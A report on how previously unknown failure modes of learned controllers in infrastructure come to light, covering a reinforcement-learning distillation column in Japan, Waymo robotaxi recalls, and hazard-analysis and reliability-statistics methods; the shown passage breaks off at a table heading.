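# Detecting previously unobserved failure modes in learned controllers that run safety-critical infrastructure

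## What is a learned controller, and when is one of its failures new?

A learned controller is a control system that chooses its actions with a model trained on data or in simulation, instead of rules that engineers wrote. Driverless vehicles use such controllers on public roads, and a few chemical plants, heating networks and utilities run or test them. Like all control systems, they sometimes fail, and failures that nobody listed in advance are hard to detect because alarms and safety tests are mostly based on lists of known failures.

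Driverless vehicles have the most extensive public records of failures. For power, water and process plants, most of the evidence comes from simulation, operators' own accounts and older cases with conventional controllers, and these sources are not equally trustworthy.

### The control loop and the policy

An automatic controller works in a loop. Sensors measure properties of the process, such as temperature, liquid level or voltage. The controller compares the measurements with a target and computes a command. Actuators such as valves, pumps and switches carry out the command, the process responds, and the sensors measure again.

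The standard industrial controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It calculates each command from the size of the gap between measurement and target, how much that gap has added up over time, and how fast it is changing. Some plants add advanced process control (APC), which predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and sends targets to the PID loops. In both cases, engineers chose the formula and can inspect it.

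A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy, a trained function that maps what the controller observes to what it does. Most of the controllers discussed here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts the policy until the scores improve.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) formulates the control problem for process plants. At time *t* the plant is in a state *x*ₜ, such as its temperatures and concentrations, and the controller applies an input *u*ₜ, such as a coolant flow. The next state follows a probability distribution *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *u*ₜ), because disturbances make the plant only partly predictable. The controller chooses its input in each state using a policy π. Training looks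 for the π with the lowest expected total cost, E[Σ φ(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)], where φ penalises things like energy use and distance from the target. Safety limits require the state to be inside an allowed region 𝕏ₜ with probability at least 1 − δₜ, written P(*x*ₜ ∈ 𝕏ₜ) ≥ 1 − δₜ.

Two features of this set-up matter for surprise failures. First, the training objective is an average, so a condition that almost never turns up in training has little influence on the policy. Second, the randomness covers only disturbances inside a model whose structure the engineers take as given. Bloor and colleagues distinguish this from structural uncertainty, the possibility that the model describes the plant wrongly. For example, if the simulator leaves out a pipe, the policy can't learn about that pipe, however much the simulated weather varies.

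*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with the ordinary rule-based one on a factory heating network in Darmstadt, both in simulation and on the real equipment. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller did slightly better at keeping the supply hot enough, with a shortfall of 0.9 kelvin against 1.1. Over three days on the real network, its shortfall was 3.5 kelvin, while the rule-based controller's was still 1.1. The engineers had calibrated the simulator against plant data beforehand. Three days at one research factory is a small sample, and the starting conditions differed between runs, but few such comparisons exist because most studies of learned control in industrial energy systems test only in simulation.

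### Where learned controllers sit

Industrial control has layers, and a controller's layer determines how directly its mistakes affect the equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, uses the Purdue model, a common map of these layers.

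| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers for one process or line | Spotting anomalies, balancing loads, holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems for one process or line | Warning operators of early equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, stored plant data | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
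| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Improving workflows, analysing exported plant data |

Most of these uses watch, predict or recommend. Only the level 1 examples come close to a trained model acting on the process.

The Darmstadt controller operated at the supervisory layer. Every three minutes it chose which heat sources to run and at which of two preset temperatures, while the existing local controllers continued to sequence the pumps and valves. If the temperature in the buffer tank left its permitted range, control reverted to the old rules until the temperature returned to that range.

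Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, distinguishes three roles for AI in a plant: setting the valves directly, setting targets for conventional control loops that then move the valves, and suggesting targets to a person. A bad valve command affects the process immediately unless a separate protection blocks it. An operator can reject bad advice before it has any effect, though a tired or trusting operator may accept it.

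In power systems, learned systems normally advise rather than act. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation because of safety. Its notable exception is Entergy Louisiana, whose system predicts transformer failures from smart-meter data, reroutes power automatically, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Even this system is only partly autonomous, because crews also replace transformers based on its predictions.

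Evidence from 2026 also suggests that utilities use AI more to assist staff than to control the grid autonomously. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities in April and found that the most mature uses were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, reports that about 70 executives and engineers at a transatlantic meeting agreed that the near-term opportunity was to help engineers and operators work faster, not to replace them. Verdantix's *Market Insight: AI In Grid Operations* describes adoption as "limited in real-time autonomous control".

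AI that only gives advice can still be deeply embedded in operations. According to Khuhro, who works for the system's vendor, AI agents at the California grid operator check more than 500 requests for next-day equipment outages in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decisions (*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*). *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as decision support. Dziho's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a talk for the Texas regional reliability body, lists forecasting, line inspection and line rating among the real operational uses. The assistants in *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US power research institute EPRI, answer questions about alarms and set up planning studies.

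It is fair to infer from these sources that trained policies rarely act on grids without a person's approval, but none of them gives a count of the grids where this happens. Much of the research on direct control is done in simulators. For instance, the experiments in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) used a simulated network of 59 transmission lines, and each run lasted at most 200 time steps.

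### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of direct learned control in a process plant is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. ENEOS Materials runs the plant, which belonged to the chemical company JSR when the project began in 2020.

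Two valves were hard to control because they had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam, and sudden rain or snow could upset the balance. Neither PID control nor advanced process control (APC) had managed this, so operators adjusted the valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Yokogawa and the plant's engineers built a simulator of the column and trained a policy on it by reinforcement learning. They compared the policy's behaviour with past plant data, including how it responded to past problems, and trained it further when they could not explain what it did. For the next six months the policy only recommended settings, and operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. Then the engineers let it control the valves within rule-based limits, with the existing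 alarms and interlocks still active. It ran the column for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product.

Over the following year it handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had run in routine production for more than four years "without model-related problems", according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

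*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, published by Control Global, reports Sakura's remarks at Yokogawa's users' conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Because it is an operator's success story published with the vendor's support, its basic facts are probably right, but it is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. How much failure-free hours can prove is a separate question.

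The published accounts also disagree about whether the model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown in which engineers modified the plant. The companies' 2023 announcement, carried by PROCESS Worldwide, says the same model stayed in use. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with plant staff, reports that a new and more stable version started work after the shutdown, in April 2022. Perhaps the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. But if the policy changed, the controller that ran for the first 840 hours was not the one that ran afterwards, and a failure of the later version could be new even if the earlier version never showed it.

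According to the interview, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The column was fine. Surprising behaviour is not necessarily failure, and distinguishing the two requires careful wording.

### Fault, failure, failure mode, hazard, incident

Standards word these terms differently, but the distinctions are consistent enough to apply to the column. The problems described from here on are hypothetical, and neither company has reported them.

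A **fault** is something wrong inside the system, such as a level sensor that reads too low. A **failure** occurs when the system does not do what its operators require. Plant staff say the current model holds the level within 5% of its target. If that is the requirement, a level 8% above target is a failure, but an odd valve movement that keeps the level within 5% is not.

A **failure mode** is a distinct way of failing, identified by its mechanism and the conditions that trigger it. An example is "the policy overfills the column when the level sensor reads low during cold rain." "The column overfilled" describes only a result, which a jammed valve could also cause and which would then need a different repair. Sorting failures by harm would also count one mechanism as two failure modes if it spoiled a batch on one occasion and caused a leak on another.

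A **hazard** is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an overfull column of flammable liquid. An **incident** is an actual event, such as the column overfilling and liquid escaping. If an interlock shuts off the feed before liquid escapes, the event is a near miss.

The first of these terms does not fit learned controllers perfectly. A policy can fail while every sensor and valve works and the software computes exactly what training made it compute, because the weather or the feedstock is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Engineers may reasonably call the gap in the training a design fault, but they will not find it by looking for a broken part. Yokogawa (2023) allows for such failures in its definition of its product, which says the AI handles situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent".

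### Four meanings of "new"

When someone calls a failure new, they may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different response.

A failure may be **new to this operator**. Suppose maintenance staff fit a faster level sensor and the policy begins to swing the two valves back and forth. Nobody at Yokkaichi has seen this, but the vendor has, at another customer's plant. It is sensible to call the vendor first, since a diagnosis and perhaps a fix already exist. Afterwards, somebody should find out why the vendor's experience never reached Yokkaichi as a warning.

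A failure may be new because it is **absent from the hazard analysis**, the structured list of possible harms that engineers draw up before deployment. Suppose the night shift has learned to switch the controller off in heavy sleet because the level creeps up. The operators know this failure well and have recorded it in their logbook. But the engineers chose the interlocks and limits based on the analysis, so nobody has checked whether those protections would stop the failure on a night when the operators are slow to react. The plant's staff must add it to the analysis, test the protections against it, and decide whether the controller may run in sleet in the meantime. An analysis can also list a failure that no operator has seen, which is new only to the operators when it occurs.

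A failure **absent from any public record** may already be known inside the company. ENEOS and Yokogawa could have found a problem, analysed it and fixed it while every other plant with a similar controller remained exposed. Disclosing the problem would help those plants in a way that more engineering at Yokkaichi would not. This kind of newness is also hard to establish, because operators publish so little about their failures that absence from the public record is almost no evidence that a failure is new.

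The most demanding case is a failure **new in mechanism**. Suppose two columns share a steam supply, and each has a policy trained on its own simulator. Each policy's valve movements disturb the other column, and the two columns settle into a slow cycle that neither simulator could have produced. If nobody has described this chain of cause and effect, the engineers have no fix to copy and no existing test for it. They should return both columns to conventional control, keep the data, and reproduce the cycle before they trust any remedy.

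A control engineer might reasonably object that interacting loops are an old problem. Whether a mechanism counts as new depends on how finely one describes it. Every failure is old if it is described only as "a bad command from the controller", and every failure is new if the description includes every valve position. A workable test is whether an existing remedy would have prevented the failure. If so, the failure is better treated as a recurrence, meaning a further failure by a known mechanism, and the question becomes why the remedy was missing or did not work.

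## How did failures of learned controllers in public service come to light?

The best-documented recent cases involve Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary whose robotaxis ran in 15 US metropolitan areas by November 2026. This is partly because Waymo operates at a large scale. By October 2025 its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so they encountered more rare conditions, in front of more witnesses, than a small rival's cars would. The number of known failures is therefore not a reliable measure of whether Waymo's software is worse than other companies' software.

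### Why the record is mostly about cars

Robotaxis fail in public, where passengers, other drivers and police officers can film them, and some school buses have cameras that record cars passing illegally. Companies must also report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed its required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). A company that recalls its software also files a public report on the defect, often with a dated account of how it found the problem. These accounts are unusually detailed, but they come from the company whose software failed.

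In driving software, trained networks typically pick out objects in the sensor data and predict where other road users will go, while engineers write some of the rules for what the car should do next and some of the checks on the result. The split between learned and hand-written parts differs between companies and can change from one software release to the next. Waymo's recall reports on school buses and construction zones describe what the cars did without identifying which parts were trained. The cases below are therefore failures of systems that contain learned parts, and it is usually unclear whether a learned part was to blame.

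### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

People on the street made the problem public by posting videos of the stalled cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. Lurie says the company complied. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, doesn't mention the call and attributes the pause in service to the length of the outage and to officials' advice that residents stay off the streets. Both versions may be true. Waymo's staff presumably saw requests piling up,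 but the account doesn't specify when they recognised a fleet-wide problem.

Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day. Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and their remote helpers. The following Tuesday, Waymo gave a different explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the jams.

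Testing a single car would not have revealed this failure, because it occurs only when other cars are competing for the same remote workers. A car tested alone at a dark signal would stop and, if the situation was doubtful, send a request. A remote worker with nothing else to do would answer within a minute, and the car would cross, even if engineers repeated the test a thousand times.

Waymo's account doesn't include staffing levels or request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 1,000 cars share 15 remote workers and each answer takes one minute, the workers can clear 900 requests an hour.

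- On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours. The total is 500 an hour, and waits are short.
- In a small outage, 100 of the cars send two requests an hour each. The total rises to 650, which the workers can still handle.
- In a city-wide outage, all 1,000 cars would send two an hour if they kept moving. That would make 2,000 requests, more than twice what the workers can answer.

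In the city-wide outage, the queue grows until only 450 cars are still driving, which at two requests an hour each generate 900 requests an hour. The other 550 are standing at intersections, and each wait lasts about 37 minutes. Each car behaves the same way as the affected cars did in the small outage. Real streets would probably be worse than this simplified case, since a stalled car obstructs the cars behind it.

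The example fits Waymo's statement that the confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. It also means that the rule, a safety precaution, caused the stoppage and became less safe as the fleet grew.

The failure was new to Waymo, at least at that scale. The company's hazard analysis isn't public, so it's unclear whether it included this failure. The mechanism is old, since call centres and telephone exchanges have long faced sudden peaks in demand, and their engineers plan capacity for them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case" because California loses power all the time.

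Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. He and Cummings both wanted extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Koopman also suggested mock disaster drills with city officials.

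Waymo replied that it was adapting the confirmation rule to its current scale and sending its cars information about regional outages, so that they would cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and expand its training for first responders. The changes to the cars are a sensible remedy for dark signals. But an earthquake could leave hundreds of cars needing help because of rubble, closed roads or dead phone networks, and knowing about the power cut would resolve few of those requests. Waymo did not list more remote staff or a test of the whole fleet under load, so its reply leaves most of Koopman's objection unanswered.

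### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas and other US states must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo cars repeatedly failed to stop, including after a software fix.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend |
| Mid-September | The release reaches much of the fleet |
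| September 22 | First known event |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| January 12, 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's monitoring of its cars detected the first known event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the school bus had retracted its stop arm. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. This may have been a different event, since the Atlanta car stopped before it moved off. WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus that month, according to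 WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. NHTSA had one media report, but reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that earlier events of the same kind were likely, given two million miles of driving a week. The locations of the known events partly reflect where there were cameras. Much of the later evidence came from Austin, whose school buses have enforcement cameras. In Atlanta, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, discovery depended on someone happening to see a car drive around a stopped bus.

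According to the recall report, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and this feature hadn't caused the problem in earlier releases. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Companies commonly train the prediction part of driving software on data, so a learned component may well have contributed, but the report doesn't establish this.

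An update had created this failure mode, so it was new to Waymo. Koopman argued that if the behaviour was new, the miles Waymo's cars had already driven were evidence about different software. Those cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the update. Crash statistics would not have exposed the problem either, because none of the events behind the recall involved a collision. Waymo's cars could have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as the company claimed, while still passing school buses.

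Waymo completed the fix about two months after the broad rollout. It considered the fix sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the next important event by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, on a clear morning in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles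 also passed it, and nobody crashed.

The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing the rule against holding up a bus over the need to stay stopped for it. In January, the car had stopped, but it moved because a person supplied false information. It would have moved even if the fix had worked perfectly. If a failure counts as a recurrence only when an existing fix should have prevented it, the January event is a second failure mode with the same outcome.

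That judgement is provisional, because the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the software needed help to recognise flashing lights in daylight. If it needed help because it is poor at recognising bus signals, the worker's mistake was only the last step in the failure, and better training for remote staff would not fix that weakness.

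The other later events are harder to classify. The query that NHTSA opened in November covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That post is a blog's reading of the federal document, in which the total is withheld as confidential. Waymo responds that it has received no citations since March.

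The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo completed the fix, and the period afterwards was several times longer. People in Austin and Atlanta were also watching more closely by then. So the majority figure is good evidence that cars kept passing buses after the fix, but weak evidence about whether they did so less often.

Koopman wrote of two failed fixes, which treats all the events as one problem. Parents at a bus stop would see them that way too, but engineers need to know whether the same defect recurred. If it did, they would need to revisit the November software change. If a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer, they would need a different repair, such as keeping the car stopped until a second person has checked. The regulator also faces the risk that a fix may correct the defect named in a recall but leave children exposed to a different failure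 that looks the same to bystanders.

### Closed freeway lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and it had a long history.

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, began installing new software on June 16, and began returning to freeways on June 25, according to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's safety committee reviewed the May events within a day, but the chronology doesn't identify the alarm or report that alerted it to them.

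Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall notice cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

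The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. A Waymo car's attempt to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic also contributed to the order. A driver's video of the attempt spread on social media, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The ban took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

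Accounts differ on when three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, the event that the DMV emphasised. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5. KQED's November 17 report places it in the previous week, which fits the recall notice's account of three cars on November 9. The later date is more likely, and would mean that the cars failed after the November 6 update.

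The freeway failures look like a recurrence. Waymo attributed the May events to cars failing to recognise a construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, and the June software addressed both problems. The November notice describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which overlaps with the recognition problem. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the June repair was inadequate or the cars encountered a kind of closure it did not cover.

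Keeping the cars off freeways limits where they can drive until a repair exists. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier interim remedy, which Waymo used in May 2026 after finding that its cars might slow but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads.

The other November recall came after a collision revealed a problem at intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Apparently the car did not stay stopped once the officer was out of sight, whereas a human driver would normally remember the instruction. Waymo finished installing the fix on November 6, but these accounts don't include the date of the collision,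 so the time from failure to repair is unknown. The mechanism differs from those in the school-bus and construction-zone recalls, so on this limited record it is a new failure mode.

News reports also disagree about the size of the November recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a figure of 3,871 vehicles, while Rivers gives 4,488. In the federal filings, the earlier construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The November documents, as Rivers reports them, cover 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The correct figure for November is therefore 4,488, and the smaller one almost certainly comes from the earlier recall. Both figures count vehicles with the software, not known failures; the closed-lane recall is based on 11 known events.

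### Power, water, rail and process plants

There is much less public evidence about learned controllers in other infrastructure. The operators' accounts, surveys, trials and simulations available for plants and grids include no independent investigation of a failure in service. These sources are not enough to estimate how often such controllers fail, or to draw any conclusion about those in water systems and railways.

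It would be a mistake to read this silence as a good safety record. Few plants let a trained policy act directly on equipment, so there have been few chances for one to fail. A failure that does happen must also pass through several stages before outsiders hear of it:

expected public reports = failures × P(noticed) × P(traced to the controller, if noticed) × P(published, if traced)

Suppose learned controllers in some industry fail ten times. Staff notice half of the failures, trace a fifth of those to the controller, and publish a tenth of the ones they trace. These fractions are invented, but they don't seem extreme. The expected number of public reports is 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and if the failures are independent, the chance of no public report is about 90%.

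Each stage is harder to pass in a plant than on a street. There are no bystanders to film a distillation column, so noticing a failure depends on the operator's own instruments and staff. A guard layer that works well can also hide a failure. If a fallback like Darmstadt's returned control to the old rules, an operator who saw only that the building was warm and the mode had briefly changed might have no reason to investigate.

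Tracing a failure to its cause is difficult because a log entry such as "high level, feed shut off" could result from a bad command from the policy, a faulty sensor or a sudden storm. If an operator takes over by hand before the alarm sounds, there may be no entry.

Publication is the weakest stage in bringing failures to light. The operator and the vendor both have commercial reasons to keep a failure private, and a near miss leaves no injured person or angry customer to make it public. The total number of Waymo's school-bus incidents is confidential, even with a federal regulator, bus cameras and television crews involved. For the ENEOS column, outsiders cannot check how the plant's staff classified any problems.

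## Why do failure modes survive testing and hazard analysis?

Before engineers deploy a controller, they usually list how the system could cause harm and run it to see whether it fails. The list is hard to write for a learned controller because its policy has no separate parts to examine one by one. Engineers can test any controller, but even years without a failure are weaker evidence of safety than one might expect.

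### Three ways to list failures

In an invented example for comparing the methods, a pumping station fills a hilltop tank that supplies a town with water. Every minute, a learned controller reads the tank level, the pipe pressure, the time and the electricity price, and sets the speed of two pumps. The tank must not overflow or run dry.

The policy has a flaw that nobody knows about. In its training simulator, electricity always became cheap by midnight, so the policy learned to wait for a low price before refilling the tank. During one cold, windless week, the price stays high all night. The policy keeps the pumps slow, and the tank runs dry at breakfast time, even though every sensor and pump is working.

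In a **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, engineers write down how each part of the system could fail, what would follow, and how staff would notice.

| Part | Way of failing | Effect | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | Reads too high | Pumps slow down, tank drains | Level doesn't match measured flow |
| Pump A | Seizes | Tank fills slowly | Motor current jumps |
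| Policy | Sets pump speed too low | Tank drains | Low-level alarm |

The last row is true but not very useful, because it describes a result and not a mechanism. The engineers can't add detail by inspecting the policy, because the thousands of numerical weights in a neural network have no individual functions, and none of them is broken on the night of the high price. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) notes that FMEA and fault trees both rely on a modular design, whereas reinforcement learning produces a single mapping from observations to actions.

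To build a **fault tree**, engineers write the unwanted event at the top, here "the tank runs dry", and work backwards to its causes, which branch out below it. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins conditions that must occur together. If the engineers know how often the events at the bottom happen, they can calculate how often the top event will.

Suppose the tank runs dry only if the pumps deliver too little water for hours and nobody responds to the low-level alarm. Long power cuts and double pump breakdowns each happen once in 100 years, and staff miss one alarm in ten. From these causes alone, the tank would run dry (0.01 + 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The policy adds another cause with an unknown rate of *x* per year, so the total becomes (0.02 + *x*) × 0.1 and depends almost entirely on *x*. If *x* is one per year, the tank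 runs dry about once in ten years.

Multiplying by 0.1 also assumes that staff are as alert during this failure as at any other time, but the policy waits for cheap power at night, when the fewest people are on shift.

**Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** comes closer to finding the flaw. Its main text is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Analysts using STPA look for inadequate control, which can cause an accident even when no part has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, so the computer registers that the craft has landed and disables the thrusters in mid-air.

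The analysts first name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people. They then consider whether each control action could be dangerous if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short (the list in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). For the pumps, this produces entries such as "the policy starts refilling too late for the morning demand". A diagram that included Waymo's remote staff could have led analysts to "confirmation arrives too late", the failure that stranded cars in San Francisco.

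Analysts must next work out why the unsafe action might occur, which is harder with a learned policy than with a conventional controller. In a conventional controller, they could read the rule "start refilling when the price drops below this value", and somebody would probably ask what happens if the price never drops that low. A learned policy contains no such rule. Analysts can list likely causes, such as a bad sensor or a delayed signal, but they will include a night when the price stays high only if someone happens to think of it.

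STPA is still worth doing because engineers can sometimes block an unsafe action without knowing its cause. For example, an interlock that runs the pumps whenever the tank falls to a quarter full would prevent this failure and many others, so the town would keep its water even though the analysis missed the failure mode.

Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the missing causal analysis with experiments. They divide a policy's task into phases and test each phase under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and slow actuators. In their demonstration, a simulated drone had to fly around a tree. It succeeded in all 20 runs without wind, in 95% of runs in wind of 4.5 metres per second, and in 55% at 9 metres per second. Even without wind, it came closer to the tree than the rules allowed.

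These experiments can expose weaknesses that nobody would find by inspecting the network. But engineers choose which disturbances to apply, so the tests, like the list, omit any condition that nobody considered. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding every failure and may miss rare cases.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, deals directly with what such lists leave out. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. The standard divides situations by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. It does not apply to the pumps, but the division fits them well.

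| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An ordinary weekday | A level sensor that reads too high |
| **Unknown** | A local festival that nobody simulated, which the policy handles well | A night when power stays expensive |

Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and evaluate what remains. For unknown ones, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, according to the clauses quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). They don't have to show that no unknown hazardous situations exist. Risk depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm it does, not on the number of situations in a category.

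This requirement is reasonable, but the standard gives little help in meeting it. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard to reinforcement learning and finds it vague on how to uncover unknown hazards and on what evidence would be acceptable for a particular machine-learning method.

There may also be too many rare hazards to find. Suppose 1,000 situations each make a policy fail once in 1,000 years. Together they cause about one failure a year. When engineers fix the situation behind this year's failure, they reduce the failure rate by only a tenth of a percent. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if hazards are spread out like this, finding enough of them could be economically infeasible.

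There is evidence that ordinary software has a long tail of faults that rarely cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Learned controllers seem unlikely to have a shorter tail, since rare conditions have little influence on their training.

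### The rule of three

A controller that has never failed could be extremely reliable, or it could have been lucky. Statisticians can limit how much luck is plausible.

Assume that failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that a failure is no more or less likely because of what happened earlier. The chance of no failures in *n* hours is then e^(−λ*n*). Now find the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

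e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the failure rate were above 3/*n* per hour, the chance of running for *n* hours without a failure would be less than 5%. So after *n* hours without a failure, 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This formula, known as the rule of three, also works when *n* is a number of separate trials instead of hours. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients and report no complications.

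The ENEOS column's first 35 days of learned control were 840 hours, and four years of continuous running would be about 35,000.

| Failure-free running | Failure rate that the record can't exclude |
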